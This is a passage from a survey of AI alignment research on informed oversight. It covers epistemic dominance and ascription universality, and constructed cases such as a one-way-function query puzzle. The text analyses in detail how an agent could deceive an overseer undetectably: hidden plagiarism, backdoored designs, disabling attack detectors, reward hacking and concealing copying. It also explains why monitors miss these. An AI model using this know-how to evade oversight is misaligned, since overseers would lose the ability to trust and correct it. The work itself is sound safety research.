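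Another of Demski's cases is much closer to ordinary oversight than the Omega case. An AI expects a plan to do great good, people expect it to do great harm, and there is no time to find out who is right. An AI that relies on its own beliefs carries out the plan, while one that relies on human beliefs doesn't. The obvious objection is that human beliefs are often poor. If the AI knew the winning lottery numbers, its owner would presumably want it to buy the ticket, even though the owner thinks lottery tickets are a waste of money. Demski replied that this depends on what the owner thinks of the AI. An owner who believes the AI is reliable about lotteries will approve of it buying tickets when it is confident, but one who has good reason to think it unreliable won't, and shouldn't want it to buy them.

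The AI still needs its own beliefs to predict what people would think, but it uses them to estimate how people would judge the plan rather than what the plan would cause. Christiano's hybrid divides the work the same way.

### From evidence to beliefs

Perfect Bayesians immediately draw every conclusion that follows from their evidence, but real agents and overseers don't, so an agent can work out a logical fact that an overseer with the same data has missed. Partitions can't represent this difference, because the result of a computation is the same in every possible world. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano (2019) tried to restate "better informed" so that it would also apply to reasoners with limited time.

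The obvious definition is that one reasoner is better informed than another if its estimate of every quantity is more accurate. No reasoner can achieve that, since even true information sometimes moves an estimate the wrong way. When the die shows a 2, learning that the number is even raises the expected number from 3.5 to 4. Christiano therefore defined the term by trust. Take two sets of beliefs, E₁ and E₂, and think of each as a huge table with an expected value for every quantity. A third set of beliefs, E, belongs to whoever is comparing them. Then E₁ *epistemically dominates* E₂ from the standpoint of E if

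E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[ E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂) ]

for every quantity X and every fact Φ about the two tables. X has to be bounded, so that it stays within fixed limits. Φ has to be "nice", which roughly means simple to state and possible to confirm by checking finitely many entries to limited precision. The restriction on Φ is there to avoid paradoxes when X itself depends on what E₁ contains.

Suppose X is the chance that a bridge will need repairs this year. Someone with beliefs E learns that the estimate is about 80% under E₁ and about 30% under E₂. If E₁ dominates E₂, their own estimate becomes about 80%, and nothing more they learn about E₂ will pull it towards 30%, because they treat E₁ as already including everything useful in E₂. When two Bayesians share a prior, the one with the finer partition dominates the one with the coarser partition from the standpoint of that prior, so the 2016 model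 is a special case.

The definition also covers how the beliefs came about. One program might calculate an answer at length, and another might have the same answer written into it as a guess. Even if the answer is right, someone can trust the calculation and not the guess.

### What a computation believes

Comparing an overseer's beliefs with an agent's requires a way to determine what each believes. Christiano treats the overseer's answers to questions as its beliefs. This doesn't work for the agent, which may not answer honestly or may not answer questions at all.

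An observer could instead ascribe beliefs to the agent in several ways. When a chess program makes a move, the observer can assume it is trying to win and infer which lines of play it considers good. If a program outputs 1 for the number 113,327 and would have output 0 had the number been composite, it in some sense knows that the number is prime. Christiano isn't sure that anyone can make this precise, since the number couldn't have been composite. An observer can also ascribe beliefs to part of a program, such as a component that arranges data in memory according to how it expects the program to use that data.

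A commenter objected that such inferences don't have unique answers. The commenter had earlier shown that nobody can deduce a person's preferences from their behaviour without assumptions about how rational they are, and expected the same problem with beliefs. Christiano replied that he requires the overseer to dominate the beliefs that *any* reasonable method ascribes to the agent, and doesn't need to find the agent's real beliefs.

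Silly ascriptions add little difficulty to this task, even though it sounds harder. For example, an observer could ascribe to an adding machine firm beliefs about which sums please God. Nobody has a reason to trust those beliefs, so the overseer can dominate them without effort. Only beliefs that the program reaches through substantial work, such as a long search or calculation, are hard to dominate.

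The answer still depends on the word "reasonable". Christiano's rule of thumb is that ascribing knowledge to a system mustn't itself supply that knowledge. If a program prints "yes" in reply to everything, it would be unreasonable to say that it knows Fermat's Last Theorem, because whoever asked about the theorem supplied all the content. Clear cases like this are easy to judge, but Christiano admitted that he was relying only on examples, and he called this the biggest source of informality in his definition.

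### Overseers that grow with the agent

No single overseer can dominate every computation, because some computations will always be more sophisticated than it is. Christiano therefore considered a family of overseers A[C], where C is the computation to oversee and A[C] has more resources when C is more complex. The family is *ascription universal* if, for every C, A[C]'s answers dominate all the beliefs that reasonable methods ascribe to C. He wanted A[C] to be only slightly more powerful than C, since an overseer that needed a million times C's resources would be of little use.

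In the idealised variant, A[C] depends only on how complex C is, and some part of the overseer can search perfectly for the most useful information. Debate between perfect debaters is one candidate. Two others use HCH ("humans consulting HCH"), an imaginary process in which a person answers a question with help from copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, and so on. The first, max-HCH, replaces HCH's limited search with a perfect one. In the second, one HCH process rates possible advice about a question, the search picks the highest-rated advice, and another HCH process uses it to answer. Christiano hoped to show that, for some constant k > 1, max-HCH with k times the budget dominates max-HCH with the original budget.

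Real overseers can't search perfectly, so in the practical variant A[C] can use C itself as a hint. If C is a neural network in training, the overseer might look at its internal activations and training data, or train alongside it with shared weights. Christiano didn't expect a practical overseer to be universal unless its idealised counterpart was. This splits the problem into whether the design would work with perfect search and whether the hints are good enough to make up for imperfect search.

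### The argument for oversight

In a revised version of his "Informed oversight" post, Christiano used universality to argue that approval training works. The overseer has beliefs E₁ and gives each action a the score R(a) = E₁[U(a)]. The argument assumes that the agent always picks the action with the higher score, and it sets aside how the agent behaves in situations unlike its training.

1. The agent picks action a₁ over action a₂, so a₁ has the higher score.
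2. The score is the overseer's expectation of true value, so the overseer expects a₁ to be better.
3. The overseer's beliefs dominate the agent's from the designers' standpoint, so the designers expect a₁ to be better too.

In the formula, let X be U(a₁) − U(a₂), the amount by which a₁ is better. Let Φ include the fact that E₁[X] is positive, along with anything else the designers learn about what the agent believes. The right-hand side is then positive, so the left-hand side, the designers' own expectation of X, is positive as well. If X is instead the value of a single action, the formula becomes

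E[U(a) | Φ] = E[R(a) | Φ].

This is the matching condition seen from the designers' standpoint, with facts about the overseer's and agent's beliefs in place of the agent's evidence.

Christiano had earlier worried that an agent asked to write an original story might copy from an obscure book that the overseer could never find by searching. A universal overseer would know about the copying because the agent knows, and would give the story a low score. The same reasoning applies to an agent that designs a computer with a backdoor for attackers. If the agent has good reason to think the backdoor will work, the overseer knows about it too.

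The agent might still trick the overseer by luck, for example by acting on an assumption that seems foolish but turns out to be right. Dominance only means that the designers don't expect this, and anyone who tries a huge number of agents may well find one that gets lucky. Christiano's remedy is for the overseer to dominate the whole process that selected the agent. He gave the same answer to Hubinger's *Nuances with ascription universality* (2019) about deceptive behaviour that comes from training rather than from the agent's own reasoning.

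### Trust depends on who is judging

Dominance is always relative to a standpoint, which limits what we can conclude from the argument. In Christiano's example, engineers at Google conclude that their AI serves its users well. A user with different beliefs may disagree, and the definition doesn't settle who is right. Christiano doesn't think this is unusual, since people already rely on products whose makers they might disagree with.

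He also defends the use of expectations in place of facts. People worry about advanced AI because they have reasons to expect harm. If a technique removes those reasons, it has dealt with the problem that motivated the work, even though something could still go wrong. That is a fair goal for an engineer. But the assurance depends on the designer's beliefs, and a designer who understands the risks poorly can be confidently wrong.

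The definition is also hard for an overseer to satisfy. A commenter pointed out that the equation fails if X is a random number the judge has just thought of, because the overseer can't know it. The commenter suggested requiring only that, once the judge has the overseer's estimate of X, further facts about the two sets of beliefs shouldn't change the judge's mind. Christiano replied with a counterexample in which X = Z[Y], where Y is a bit (0 or 1) that only the judge knows, and Z[0] and Z[1] are quantities that the overseer knows and the judge doesn't.

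For example, a traveller knows that she is going to Leeds, but the overseer thinks Leeds and York are equally likely. The overseer knows that the Leeds train will be 30 minutes late and the York train 10 minutes late, so it estimates her delay at 20 minutes. If she hears only that estimate, she may accept it. If the overseer also tells her how late the Leeds train will be, she changes her estimate to 30 minutes. The weaker requirement therefore fails too, and the overseer still has to know where she is going.

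To choose actions, the overseer presumably needs only the facts that affect how good those actions are. A random number in someone's head is rarely such a fact, but a traveller's destination is, and so are many other things that people know and never write down. The need for such knowledge is a problem for designs that limit what the human in the overseer can see. Christiano expected such a limit to be necessary, because arbitrarily complex inputs could lead a person to behave badly. But the limit also prevents the person from using knowledge that requires larger inputs, so the overseer no longer knows everything its designers know.

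It might still be universal from the standpoint of someone who knows less. When a commenter asked why anyone should trust that standpoint, Christiano compared it to learning that an AI would look safe to you if you knew little chemistry. The AI might cause some disaster that a chemist would have foreseen, but he thought you should still feel fairly reassured overall. That seems too generous if the missing knowledge matters for safety. Christiano considered the definition's dependence on a standpoint a flaw. He hoped a better definition would rest on which beliefs are justified, though he noted that philosophers have long worked on similar questions without finding an adequate answer.

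### How an overseer could learn what an agent knows

An overseer can't protect itself by ignoring methods it doesn't understand. Suppose a computation searches through many simple programs, finds one that labels photographs well, and runs it on a new photograph. The program's success is evidence that it captures something true about photographs, so the overseer has to know whatever the program can detect in the new one. For some methods, the overseer needs little or no extra knowledge. Christiano thinks that linear regression, a standard way of fitting a straight line to data, probably contains no knowledge that its user lacks, although it finds the line much faster than the user could by hand.

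*Towards formalizing universality* describes several kinds of program that such a search might find. The easiest case is a program that reasons from explicit rules, such as "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying." The overseer can follow the program's deductions, see that the rules predict the past data well, and conclude by Bayes' rule that they are probably true. It can then use the rules to reach the program's other conclusions.

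A program that simulates a room atom by atom is a harder case. If Alice and Bob are in the room, the simulation contains a lot of information about them, but only as positions of atoms. The overseer has to find a "bridging" hypothesis that connects the atoms to people. Christiano hopes that finding one isn't much harder than finding the simulation was, because the simulation had to answer questions about people to be selected.

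Christiano's hardest example is a program that forecasts the stock market in a way no person would. It finds the large table of numbers that maximises a particular formula, subject to certain algebraic constraints, and reads the forecast from one entry. The other entries may represent accurate beliefs about many other things, but they are unlabelled. Christiano suggested that a good Bayesian could work out what they represent, because the right labels would explain both why the constraints hold and why the forecasts succeed. A single explanation for both would be simpler, and so more probable, than two unrelated ones. He called this "pretty speculative" and noted that he had no formal account of Bayesian reasoning for this case.

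He was less worried about agents that design new ways of reasoning. If an agent has good reasons to think its new method will work, an overseer that dominates the agent's beliefs knows those reasons and can start from them when it examines the method.

### Whether any system is universal

Christiano didn't claim to have found a universal system. He thought his idealised candidates would fail if the people in them could receive any kind of input, and might need further protection even if inputs were restricted. He didn't think any of his practical candidates was plausibly universal without some additional mechanism. Nobody appears to have shown since that any system is universal, in either variant. A proof would first need a precise rule for when it is reasonable to ascribe a belief, and the definition still lacks one. The existing proofs, for Christiano's two Bayesians and for the off-switch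 game, assume perfect reasoners.

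## The view that agents find considerations no overseer will see

In spring 2016, Taylor and Christiano both argued that the approval score can fail to match true value because real agents and overseers, unlike perfect Bayesians, have to work out what follows from what they know. While an agent is choosing an action, it learns logical facts about that particular action. An overseer can be smarter, have all the same data and know many more logical facts, and still be unlikely to find the ones relevant to that action.

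Extra computing power may not help an overseer find what the agent knows. An agent can multiply two 300-digit primes in a fraction of a second, but an overseer who sees only the product could not recover the primes by any method known for ordinary computers, even with a million times as much computing power.

How much harm this does depends on what the agent has found. It may know that its action is good and get no credit for it. It is much worse if the agent finds a bad action that the overseer rates highly.

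### Good work that earns no credit

The entry signed jessicat gives the example of a partly solved Sudoku. The agent fills in some of the squares of a very large puzzle with many valid solutions, and its answer is good if at least one full solution contains it. A partial answer can obey every rule and still have no valid completion. The overseer can solve the puzzle too, but will probably find a different solution, which doesn't show whether the agent's answer can be completed.

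Suppose the overseer knows from experience that 30% of the answers that break no rule can be completed, and so gives each of them a score of 0.3. An agent that solved the whole puzzle before copying out part of it knows its answer is worth 1, but it gets 0.3. An agent that guessed, while avoiding only obvious clashes, also gets 0.3. Training therefore gives the agent no reason to solve the puzzle.

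Taylor gives a purer version using a *one-way function*, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. SHA-256, a standard function for fingerprinting files, is believed to be one. Call the function O, and say that a string y is good if y = O(111x) for some short string x. The agent can pick any short x, put 111 in front of it and compute a good y at once. The overseer sees only y, which looks random whether or not it is good.

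### Bad work that looks good

Taylor's other example with a one-way function reverses the goal: y is good only if it is *not* equal to O(111x) for any short x. The agent is supposed to produce a random string, which will almost certainly be good. If it computes O(111x) instead, the overseer can't tell. Taylor compares this to asking for pictures that contain no hidden messages when the overseer can't detect them. The overseer then has to give every picture the same score, so it rewards either all of them or none.

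Christiano's plagiarism example works the same way. Suppose an agent that is meant to write something original reads a hundred books from a library of ten million and copies from one. An overseer who reads 10,000 books chosen at random has read a hundred times as much as the agent, but has only a 0.1% chance of having read the copied book. A searchable index would catch word-for-word copying, but probably not an argument the agent has reworded.

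A commenter on Christiano's later writing asked for an example with higher stakes than whether an AI can produce original art. Christiano described someone who wants an AI to protect them from attackers and rewards it whenever there seems to have been no attack. The AI looks for actions that will lead this person to believe they are safe, and disabling whatever would have revealed an attack works as well as preventing one. Even an overseer who sees every bit of data that crosses the network may miss the damage, because a harmless-looking sequence of bits can do a lot of harm.

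Similarly, an AI rewarded for making its owner rich can instead convince the owner that they are rich.

### A puzzle that counts queries

Christiano also made the argument with a toy model that measures effort by counting queries to an *oracle*, a black box that answers questions without revealing how it works. Here is a version in which the agent receives a string x of 20 bits (zeros and ones).

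The oracle O turns any string into a 400-bit string that looks random. The agent has to find a 400-bit string y for which O(y) begins with x. Each y it tries has a 1 in 2^20 chance of working, so an honest search takes about a million queries, but the overseer can check the answer with one query.

The oracle has one regularity, which both the agent and the overseer know. For any 160-bit string z, the agent can query the oracle with zxx (z followed by two copies of x) and submit the reply, O(zxx), as y, and this answer always passes the overseer's check. The agent can therefore get a passing answer with one query instead of a million. Suppose these shortcut answers do harm and are worth −1, while answers from an honest search are worth 1.

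The overseer can recognise a shortcut answer from y alone only by finding the z that produced it. The oracle's replies look random, so the overseer has to try values of z one at a time, and there are 2^160 of them (about 1.5 × 10^48). Even with a billion times as many queries as the honest search needs, the overseer's chance of finding the right z would be less than one in 10^33.

This overseer knows that the shortcut exists and can search a billion times as much as the agent, but it doesn't know where y came from. If every passing answer scores 1, the agent has no reason to use a million queries on an honest search. Training is also likely to find the shortcut first, because it takes so much less work. If the overseer becomes suspicious and gives passing answers a low score, honest searches go unrewarded too. The patch reviewer had the same problem, but a more skilled reviewer might have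 spotted the flaws, whereas no realistic amount of extra skill helps in the puzzle.

### Proving that nothing is wrong

A comment below Taylor's entry points out that her examples differ in what the agent could prove. In the Sudoku case, the agent can hand over its solution, which the overseer can check quickly. In the first one-way-function example, it can hand over x. An overseer who gives credit only to answers that come with proof would therefore get good answers in both cases.

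When an action is good because it has no hidden flaw, the agent often has no comparable evidence to show the overseer. It can prove that an essay is a copy by producing the original book, but it has no short way to prove that an essay copies nothing in a library of ten million books.

| Task | Short proof that the action is good | Short proof that it is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Partial Sudoku | The full solution | Usually none |
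| String that must come from O(111x) | The string x | None |
| String that must not come from O(111x) | None | The string x |
| Original essay | None | The copied book |
| Query puzzle | None | The string z |

An agent that has taken a shortcut won't volunteer the proof if doing so lowers its score. In the query puzzle, asking for a list of the million failed attempts doesn't help either. Almost any random string fails, so an agent that used the shortcut can make up a convincing list without trying any of the strings.

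Sometimes the overseer can change the task so that honesty is easy to check. Taylor mentions requiring the agent to generate its string y in a provably random way. For example, the overseer could supply a random number and tell the agent exactly how to turn it into y, and the agent could then prove that it had followed the instructions. Taylor doubts that this would carry over to very different problems, and it is hard to see how it could help with essays, where the overseer uses the agent for the choices it makes.

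Real decisions usually have arguments on both sides. A plan for a bridge may include good evidence that the bridge can carry the traffic but not mention a weakness in the soil. The commenter therefore thought the main difficulty was finding the negative arguments, which proposals for explanation and debate are meant to do.

### Methods that work for unknown reasons

An agent can also know something without being able to explain it. Training adjusts a network's parameters to fit complicated regularities in the data, and the network may recognise a good action without following an argument it could write down. Asking such an agent for its reasons may not give the overseer what they need. Christiano worries most about methods that "just work", and in *Towards formalizing universality* he asks whether some reasoning works even though humans fundamentally can't understand it.

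In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he imagined an AI that proposes a particle accelerator design and supports it with an inscrutable argument about physics. People can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse because they don't understand it. If they always refuse, they permanently give up a large range of things the AI could do.

Christiano agreed that it is often fine to trust such a method once it has a good record, and discussed the example of Srinivasa Ramanujan, a mathematician famous for stating theorems without proofs. If Ramanujan's intuitions turn out to be right every time someone checks them against a proof, that is good evidence for his next intuition about a similar theorem. But the record is less informative about other facts his intuitions may suggest, if they are of a kind that nobody can check.

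The hypothesis that a method is always right and the hypothesis that it is right only where people can check both predict a perfect record. By Bayes' rule, then, no number of successful checks changes their relative odds. If the first hypothesis started with a probability of 10% and the second with 1%, and the checks rule out everything else, they end up at about 91% and 9%. A system that relied on ten such methods, with independent faults, would have a 61% chance of including at least one that was wrong where nobody could check.

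A commenter worried that the second hypothesis might end up close to 50%, which would be dangerous in a system that had to make many such judgments. Christiano questioned the figure. He also thought a method that fails only where people can't check is probably not catastrophic by itself. The dangerous case is a method that pursues its own goals and gives true answers to earn trust that it will later exploit. An overseer can't distinguish this method from an honest one by its answers alone, and so has to know what is going on inside it.

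The overseer only needs to learn the information the method has about the value of its actions, not how every part of the method works. Simple methods such as linear regression may not create the problem.

### Refusing what the overseer does not understand

The most natural reply, proposed by the commenter who had asked for a higher-stakes example, is that the overseer should give a low score to any action whose rationale they can't follow. This would limit the agent to the overseer's level for now, but AI could later help the overseer become more capable.

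Christiano answered that some actions reliably turn out well even though it is very hard to discover why, and he thought these regularities might matter a great deal for intelligent behaviour. Suppose an unexplained method of scheduling repairs prevents 95 of every 100 failures, while the best method that anyone understands prevents 70. Refusing the unexplained method would let 25 more of every 100 failures happen. A more capable overseer might eventually understand it, but by then a more capable agent would have found other methods that the new overseer didn't understand. Developers who refuse such methods would also have to compete with developers who use them.

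Refusal is also harder to apply than it sounds, because the overseer may not realize they have failed to understand a bad consequence. Any real action has many consequences, and the overseer will understand some and miss others. Suppose a software update makes a search page faster and also stops a security program from recording logins. An overseer who knows only about the faster search will think they understand the update. An agent that searches through many plans may find one that has both a hidden harm and an ordinary explanation.

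The commenter replied that training should remove an agent like that. An agent that cares a little more about looking good, and a little less about its harmful aim, will produce plans that score slightly higher, so continued training should eliminate the harmful aim. Another participant agreed in theory, but pointed out that reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee finding the best possible agent. The commenter's argument also works only if the harmful aim lowers the agent's approval score, and in the query puzzle the shortcut doesn't lower it.

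The overseer could instead judge actions by their results, approving of one that works without understanding the reason for it. But the original problem returns, since the agent may know why an action that seems to have worked didn't. The security example depends on this kind of approval, because its overseer gives a high score whenever there seems to have been no attack. Christiano was describing a dilemma in which an overseer who ignores results loses the benefit of much that the agent knows, while one who relies on them rewards the agent for producing results that look good.

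MONA scores each step on its own, so it gives up some of what the agent could learn from results. In the interview with Filan, Lindner explained that later rewards don't reinforce the current action, so if the overseer doesn't see how a step leads to reward hacking, training doesn't encourage that step by default. Filan compared reward tampering to an investment, in which the agent does something unrewarding now to get high rewards later. MONA removes the incentive to do this. But it can't help when a single action earns high approval because of something the overseer has missed, as the shortcut answer does.

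The commenter also suggested that the overseer could ask how much they would approve of the action if they had thought of it themselves. They might then approve something with bad effects they hadn't foreseen, but they could make the same mistake when acting alone. Christiano thought the two cases were different because people who make sophisticated decisions normally understand why those decisions work, unless they got lucky or found them through a very powerful search like the one an agent goes through in training.

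He later conceded that overseers sometimes have to judge something good because similar things worked before, and that the danger then arises even if they don't look at results. The commenter thought this made the problem look less specific to AI training. A person defending a network with an unreliable attack detector might try many defences, one of which happens to stop the detector from registering attacks. Seeing no more alarms, they would then use that defence everywhere. This is a good objection to the idea that only a cunning agent creates the danger, because searching through many options with a measure that can be wrong is enough.

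Another suggestion was to let the overseer study the agent's training data. An agent gradually learns from thousands of scored actions, whereas an overseer who judges each action afresh doesn't. Christiano saw access to the data as a reason to think informed oversight might be possible. But the overseer would still have to extract everything the agent had learned, and he saw no guarantee that it could.

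Developers could also train the agent to imitate the overseer's decisions instead of rewarding it for approval. The agent would then get no credit for finding an action that only looks good. Christiano agreed that this would avoid the problem with the approval score, but he doubted that imitation could compete with reinforcement learning. He also thought developers would still need to know what the agent knows to check that it had learned the right behaviour for situations outside its training.

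### When training does the searching

So far, the agent has known something that the overseer missed. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, pointed out that an agent can also exploit a flaw in the evaluation without anyone knowing, including the agent. It may be thinking about something unrelated to deceiving the overseer, in a way that happens to trigger the flaw. Training selected that way of thinking from many variations because it scored well.

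Suppose there are 10,000 variants of an agent, each with a slightly different habit of phrasing its answers. All but one produce answers that score 1 and are worth 1. The remaining variant's habit triggers a fault in the evaluation, so its answers score 6 but are worth −5. No variant has information about whether its own habit triggers the fault. Given the information each variant has, the expected gap between score and true value is 11/10,000, or about 0.001, so the matching condition almost holds. But a training process that tests all 10,000 variants will keep the one that scores 6.

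In Dai's case, the agent has no plan to mislead the overseer, so reading its thoughts wouldn't reveal one. The knowledge of what misleads the overseer is in the record of which variants scored well. The overseer therefore has to keep up with what the training process has discovered, as well as what the agent knows when it acts.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, agreed that the concern was real. He proposed that the overseer keep a history of how each part of the model developed. If an attack on the evaluation takes at least a certain number of training steps to develop, the overseer can inspect models at that interval, look for an attack that is still incomplete, and retrain from just before it began. To avoid inspecting every model, the overseer could use a binary search, checking the middle of the sequence and then the middle of whichever half must contain the last model for which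 oversight worked.

This works only if the overseer isn't too easy to fool along the way. Hubinger was hopeful about this because an overseer who is merely unsure about a model can retrain it to be more transparent. Many natural attacks also depend on something the model knows and the overseer doesn't, and informed oversight is meant to remove that advantage. Dai replied that ruling out one class of attack doesn't help much unless someone can list all the others and show how the overseer would catch them. When he asked what looking for attacks would involve, Hubinger called it "the hard part" and a very open question.

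They also disagreed about how capable the training process would be. Hubinger at first expected it to be much less clever than the model it produced, so that the worst attacks would come from the model. Dai answered that even a crude process can find an attack with enough computing power, and that future processes might not be crude. Hubinger then relied on a weaker assumption, that training changes the model slowly and continuously, so there would always be an earlier model, not much weaker than the current one, that could help people oversee it. Dai wasn't convinced, because people sometimes improve things in sudden jumps and a future training algorithm might too. For example, it could predict the result of a long series of small adjustments and go there directly.

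Part of the disagreement came from different assumptions about training. In Hubinger's preferred design, the model learns to answer by imitating people who have AI assistance, and a separate signal rewards it for being transparent. Dai was much more optimistic about that design because it has fewer scores to exploit. He was mainly concerned about plans that also use reinforcement learning for the answers.

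Hubinger had made a closely related point about ascription universality. Suppose a model once searched for ways to betray its overseer, and training later compressed the results into a simple table of responses. An observer has little reason to ascribe beliefs to a table, so an overseer could dominate all the model's beliefs and still miss the plan. As with agents that get lucky, the remedy is for the overseer to dominate the whole training process. In Dai's case, that means knowing why the habit that scored 6 beat the other 9,999.

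### How far the constructed cases reach

The query puzzle shows that an overseer can be far more capable than the agent and still be unable to tell good answers from bad ones by looking at them. For the oracle, this follows from a counting argument. The examples with SHA-256 also depend on the function being hard to reverse, which almost everyone believes but nobody has proved.

Even in the puzzle, though, it is possible to give the agent the right incentive. William Saunders, in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, proposed a method for penalising bad actions that are very hard to detect. The overseer makes a check with a small chance of success, and makes the penalty larger in proportion as detection is less likely. Applied to the puzzle, the overseer picks one z at random and tests whether O(zxx) equals y. If it doesn't, the answer scores 1. If it does, the overseer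 subtracts 2^161 from that score. A shortcut answer has a 1 in 2^160 chance of being caught, so its expected score is

1 − 2^161 / 2^160 = 1 − 2 = −1,

which is its true value. The matching condition now holds, at a cost of one extra query.

Saunders acknowledges that the method works only if the agent understands the rule. An agent that learned from experience could try the shortcut a billion times a second for the age of the universe and almost certainly never be caught, so it would see a score of 1 every time. The puzzle therefore shows that training on actual scores can fail even when the expected score is correct. It doesn't rule out a score with the right expected value.

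Saunders's method has further problems when the agent is unsure whether its action is forbidden. Suppose it has to write about either Shakespeare or an obscure blog post. An essay on Shakespeare is more likely to resemble several existing books by accident, and each resemblance makes a huge penalty more likely. The agent may write about the blog post even if an essay on Shakespeare would be much more valuable. It also has a reason to prefer actions whose faults, if they have any, leave few traces. Adjusting the penalty to the true chance of detection would correct this, but Saunders notes that this chance is hard to work out.

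*Informed oversight through an entropy-maximization objective* instead proposes rewarding the agent for varying its answers. If many answers look equally good and only a few are bad, an agent that spreads its choices widely will seldom pick a bad one. Christiano replied that, in his toy model, the agent might use the shortcut with a random z each time, which gives it 2^160 different answers without any honest search. He also pointed out that bad plans can outnumber good ones, because a good plan may need every step to be right, whereas a plan with a subtle error in one step can leave the other steps free to vary.

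It is still unclear how often real tasks resemble the puzzle. Cryptographers design one-way functions to leave no usable trace of their inputs, but most other work isn't designed that way. A copied essay may change style halfway through, and a flawed program may fail a test. In the discussion of Christiano's examples, a participant who shared the worry described it mainly as the lack of a good reason to expect safe outcomes, along with some speculative accounts of how things might go wrong. That is a reason not to assume that a clever overseer will be enough, but it is much weaker evidence that clever overseers will usually fail.

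The examples also depend on the overseer seeing only the finished answer. If the overseer in the puzzle could watch the agent's queries, the string zxx would immediately reveal the shortcut. Taylor considered letting the overseer see the agent's thoughts along with its action, so that the overseer could use everything the agent knew. She noted that the overseer would then have to understand something about how the agent's mind is organised, and hoped for a solution that assumed less. The activity inside a neural network isn't as easy to read as a list of oracle queries.

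## The view that the agent can be made to disclose what it knows

Several researchers have looked for ways to pass the agent's knowledge to the overseer, so that the overseer doesn't have to rediscover it. With that knowledge, the overseer could give scores that meet the matching condition.

### Reading the computation

The most direct way to learn what an agent knows is to inspect its computation. Developers can record every number that a neural network computes, but the numbers are unlabelled, and checking them in small pieces doesn't work. The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, explains why in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. Deception depends on how neurons interact, and no single neuron can plan to deceive anyone, so an overseer who checks neurons separately will clear every network, including the deceptive ones.

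Even a complete copy of the program may not be enough to find out what the agent knows. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so that it gives the same outputs as before but nobody can learn anything else from its code in a realistic amount of time. There is no obvious reason ordinary training would scramble a network so thoroughly, but if the cryptographers are right, no method of reading finished networks works in every case. The researcher's way around this is to watch training and record each new structure as it forms, much as Hubinger wanted to keep a history of how each part of a model developed.

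### Rewarding explanations

The agent could instead explain its own action. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, describes a version that Christiano considered, in which the agent submits an explanation with each action and training maximises

approval + λ × informativeness,

where informativeness measures how much the explanation tells the overseer about the action, and λ sets how much that counts.

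The two goals conflict when a good explanation lowers the approval score. Suppose an agent writes an essay. A copied essay gets an approval score of 0.9 if the agent says nothing about the copying. If the agent names the book it copied, the approval score falls to 0.3, but the explanation is as informative as possible and scores 1. An original essay gets an approval score of 0.6, and its explanation scores only 0.2 because there is little to reveal.

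| Essay | Approval | Informativeness | Total, λ = 0.3 | Total, λ = 0.6 | Total, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied, not disclosed | 0.9 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Copied, disclosed | 0.3 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 2.30 |
| Original | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 1.00 |

No value of λ gives the original essay the highest score. It beats undisclosed copying only if 0.6 + 0.2λ > 0.9, which requires λ > 1.5, and it beats disclosed copying only if 0.6 + 0.2λ > 0.3 + λ, which requires λ < 0.375. The agent therefore copies whatever λ is, hiding it when λ is below 0.6 and disclosing it when λ is above 0.6. Some λ would work if original essays scored more than 0.78 before the λ term, but the overseer can't raise their score without already being able to recognise them.

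Developers can avoid the conflict by training the action and the explanation on separate signals. One part of the agent chooses the essay and learns only from the score the overseer gives after reading the explanation. Another part writes the explanation and learns only from how much information it gives the overseer. Revealing a copied source doesn't lower its reward, so it reveals the copying, and the overseer now gives copied essays 0.3 and original ones 0.6. The first part therefore learns to choose original essays.

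This depends on the second part being able to explain whatever the first part does. If the first part finds a way of copying that the second can't explain, the essay scores 0.9 again. The overseer also has to judge how informative an explanation is without knowing what there was to learn, and a convincing false account may seem as informative as a true one. Christiano returned to this kind of split several years later in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which gave the job of answering questions to a separately trained part of the system. The paper concluded that the obvious way of training that part was inadequate, because the part might learn to say what people would believe anyway.

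Saunders suggested in 2017 that the overseer should learn from explanations over time. The overseer scores each action before reading its explanation, but remembers all earlier explanations and rewards only new information. The first copied essay scores 0.9, and the confession adds λ. By the second, the overseer knows what to look for, so the essay scores 0.3 and the confession adds nothing. An original essay now scores higher. The agent can't gain by copying now to do better later, because training treats each essay as a separate episode.

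This works only if each explanation exposes a whole class of bad actions. An agent that only names the book it copied can copy another of ten million books and be rewarded for disclosing that too. It would have to reveal something more general, such as a sign in its computation that appears whenever it copies. Saunders admits that each type of explanation earns a reward only once, which makes explaining hard to learn. An agent may also learn a deception well before it can explain it, and until then nobody can tell that anything is wrong. Deceptions that nobody can explain in a general way would still be rewarded.

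### Making concealment too risky

Saunders's other proposal, a penalty that grows as the chance of detection falls, follows a principle he credits to Jeremy Bentham, who applied it to criminal punishment. In the essay example, hidden copying scores 0.3 more than original work. If a check catches 1% of copied essays, a penalty P deters copying when 0.01 × P > 0.3, so P has to be above 30.

A penalty that large also makes the check's mistakes more damaging. If the check wrongly flags a fraction f of original essays, they lose f × P on average, and the penalty P has to be above 0.3/(0.01 − f) for original work to score higher on average.

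| Original essays wrongly flagged | Penalty needed | Average score of an original essay at that penalty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 0.60 |
| 0.1% | 33 | 0.57 |
| 0.5% | 60 | 0.30 |
| 0.9% | 300 | −2.10 |

In the last row, an agent that can score zero by handing in nothing will stop writing once the false-alarm rate exceeds two-thirds of the detection rate. Even a check with a false-alarm rate of 0.9% is useless here if it catches only 1% of the real cases.

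To extend the method beyond plagiarism, Saunders would forbid any action that some piece of advice would show the overseer to be worse than it looks. The overseer then draws advice at random and applies the penalty if it exposes a problem. The advice could be a random set of locations in a record of the agent's memory, or it could be drawn from all texts up to some length. Nearly all of those texts are gibberish, but Saunders notes that some might persuade the overseer that safe actions are forbidden. Because the penalties are so large, even a few such false alarms would matter.

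The overseer doesn't need to know the exact chance of detection. An underestimate makes the penalty larger, which still deters actions that the agent knows are forbidden but also makes each false alarm more harmful.

### When the overseer wants a random choice

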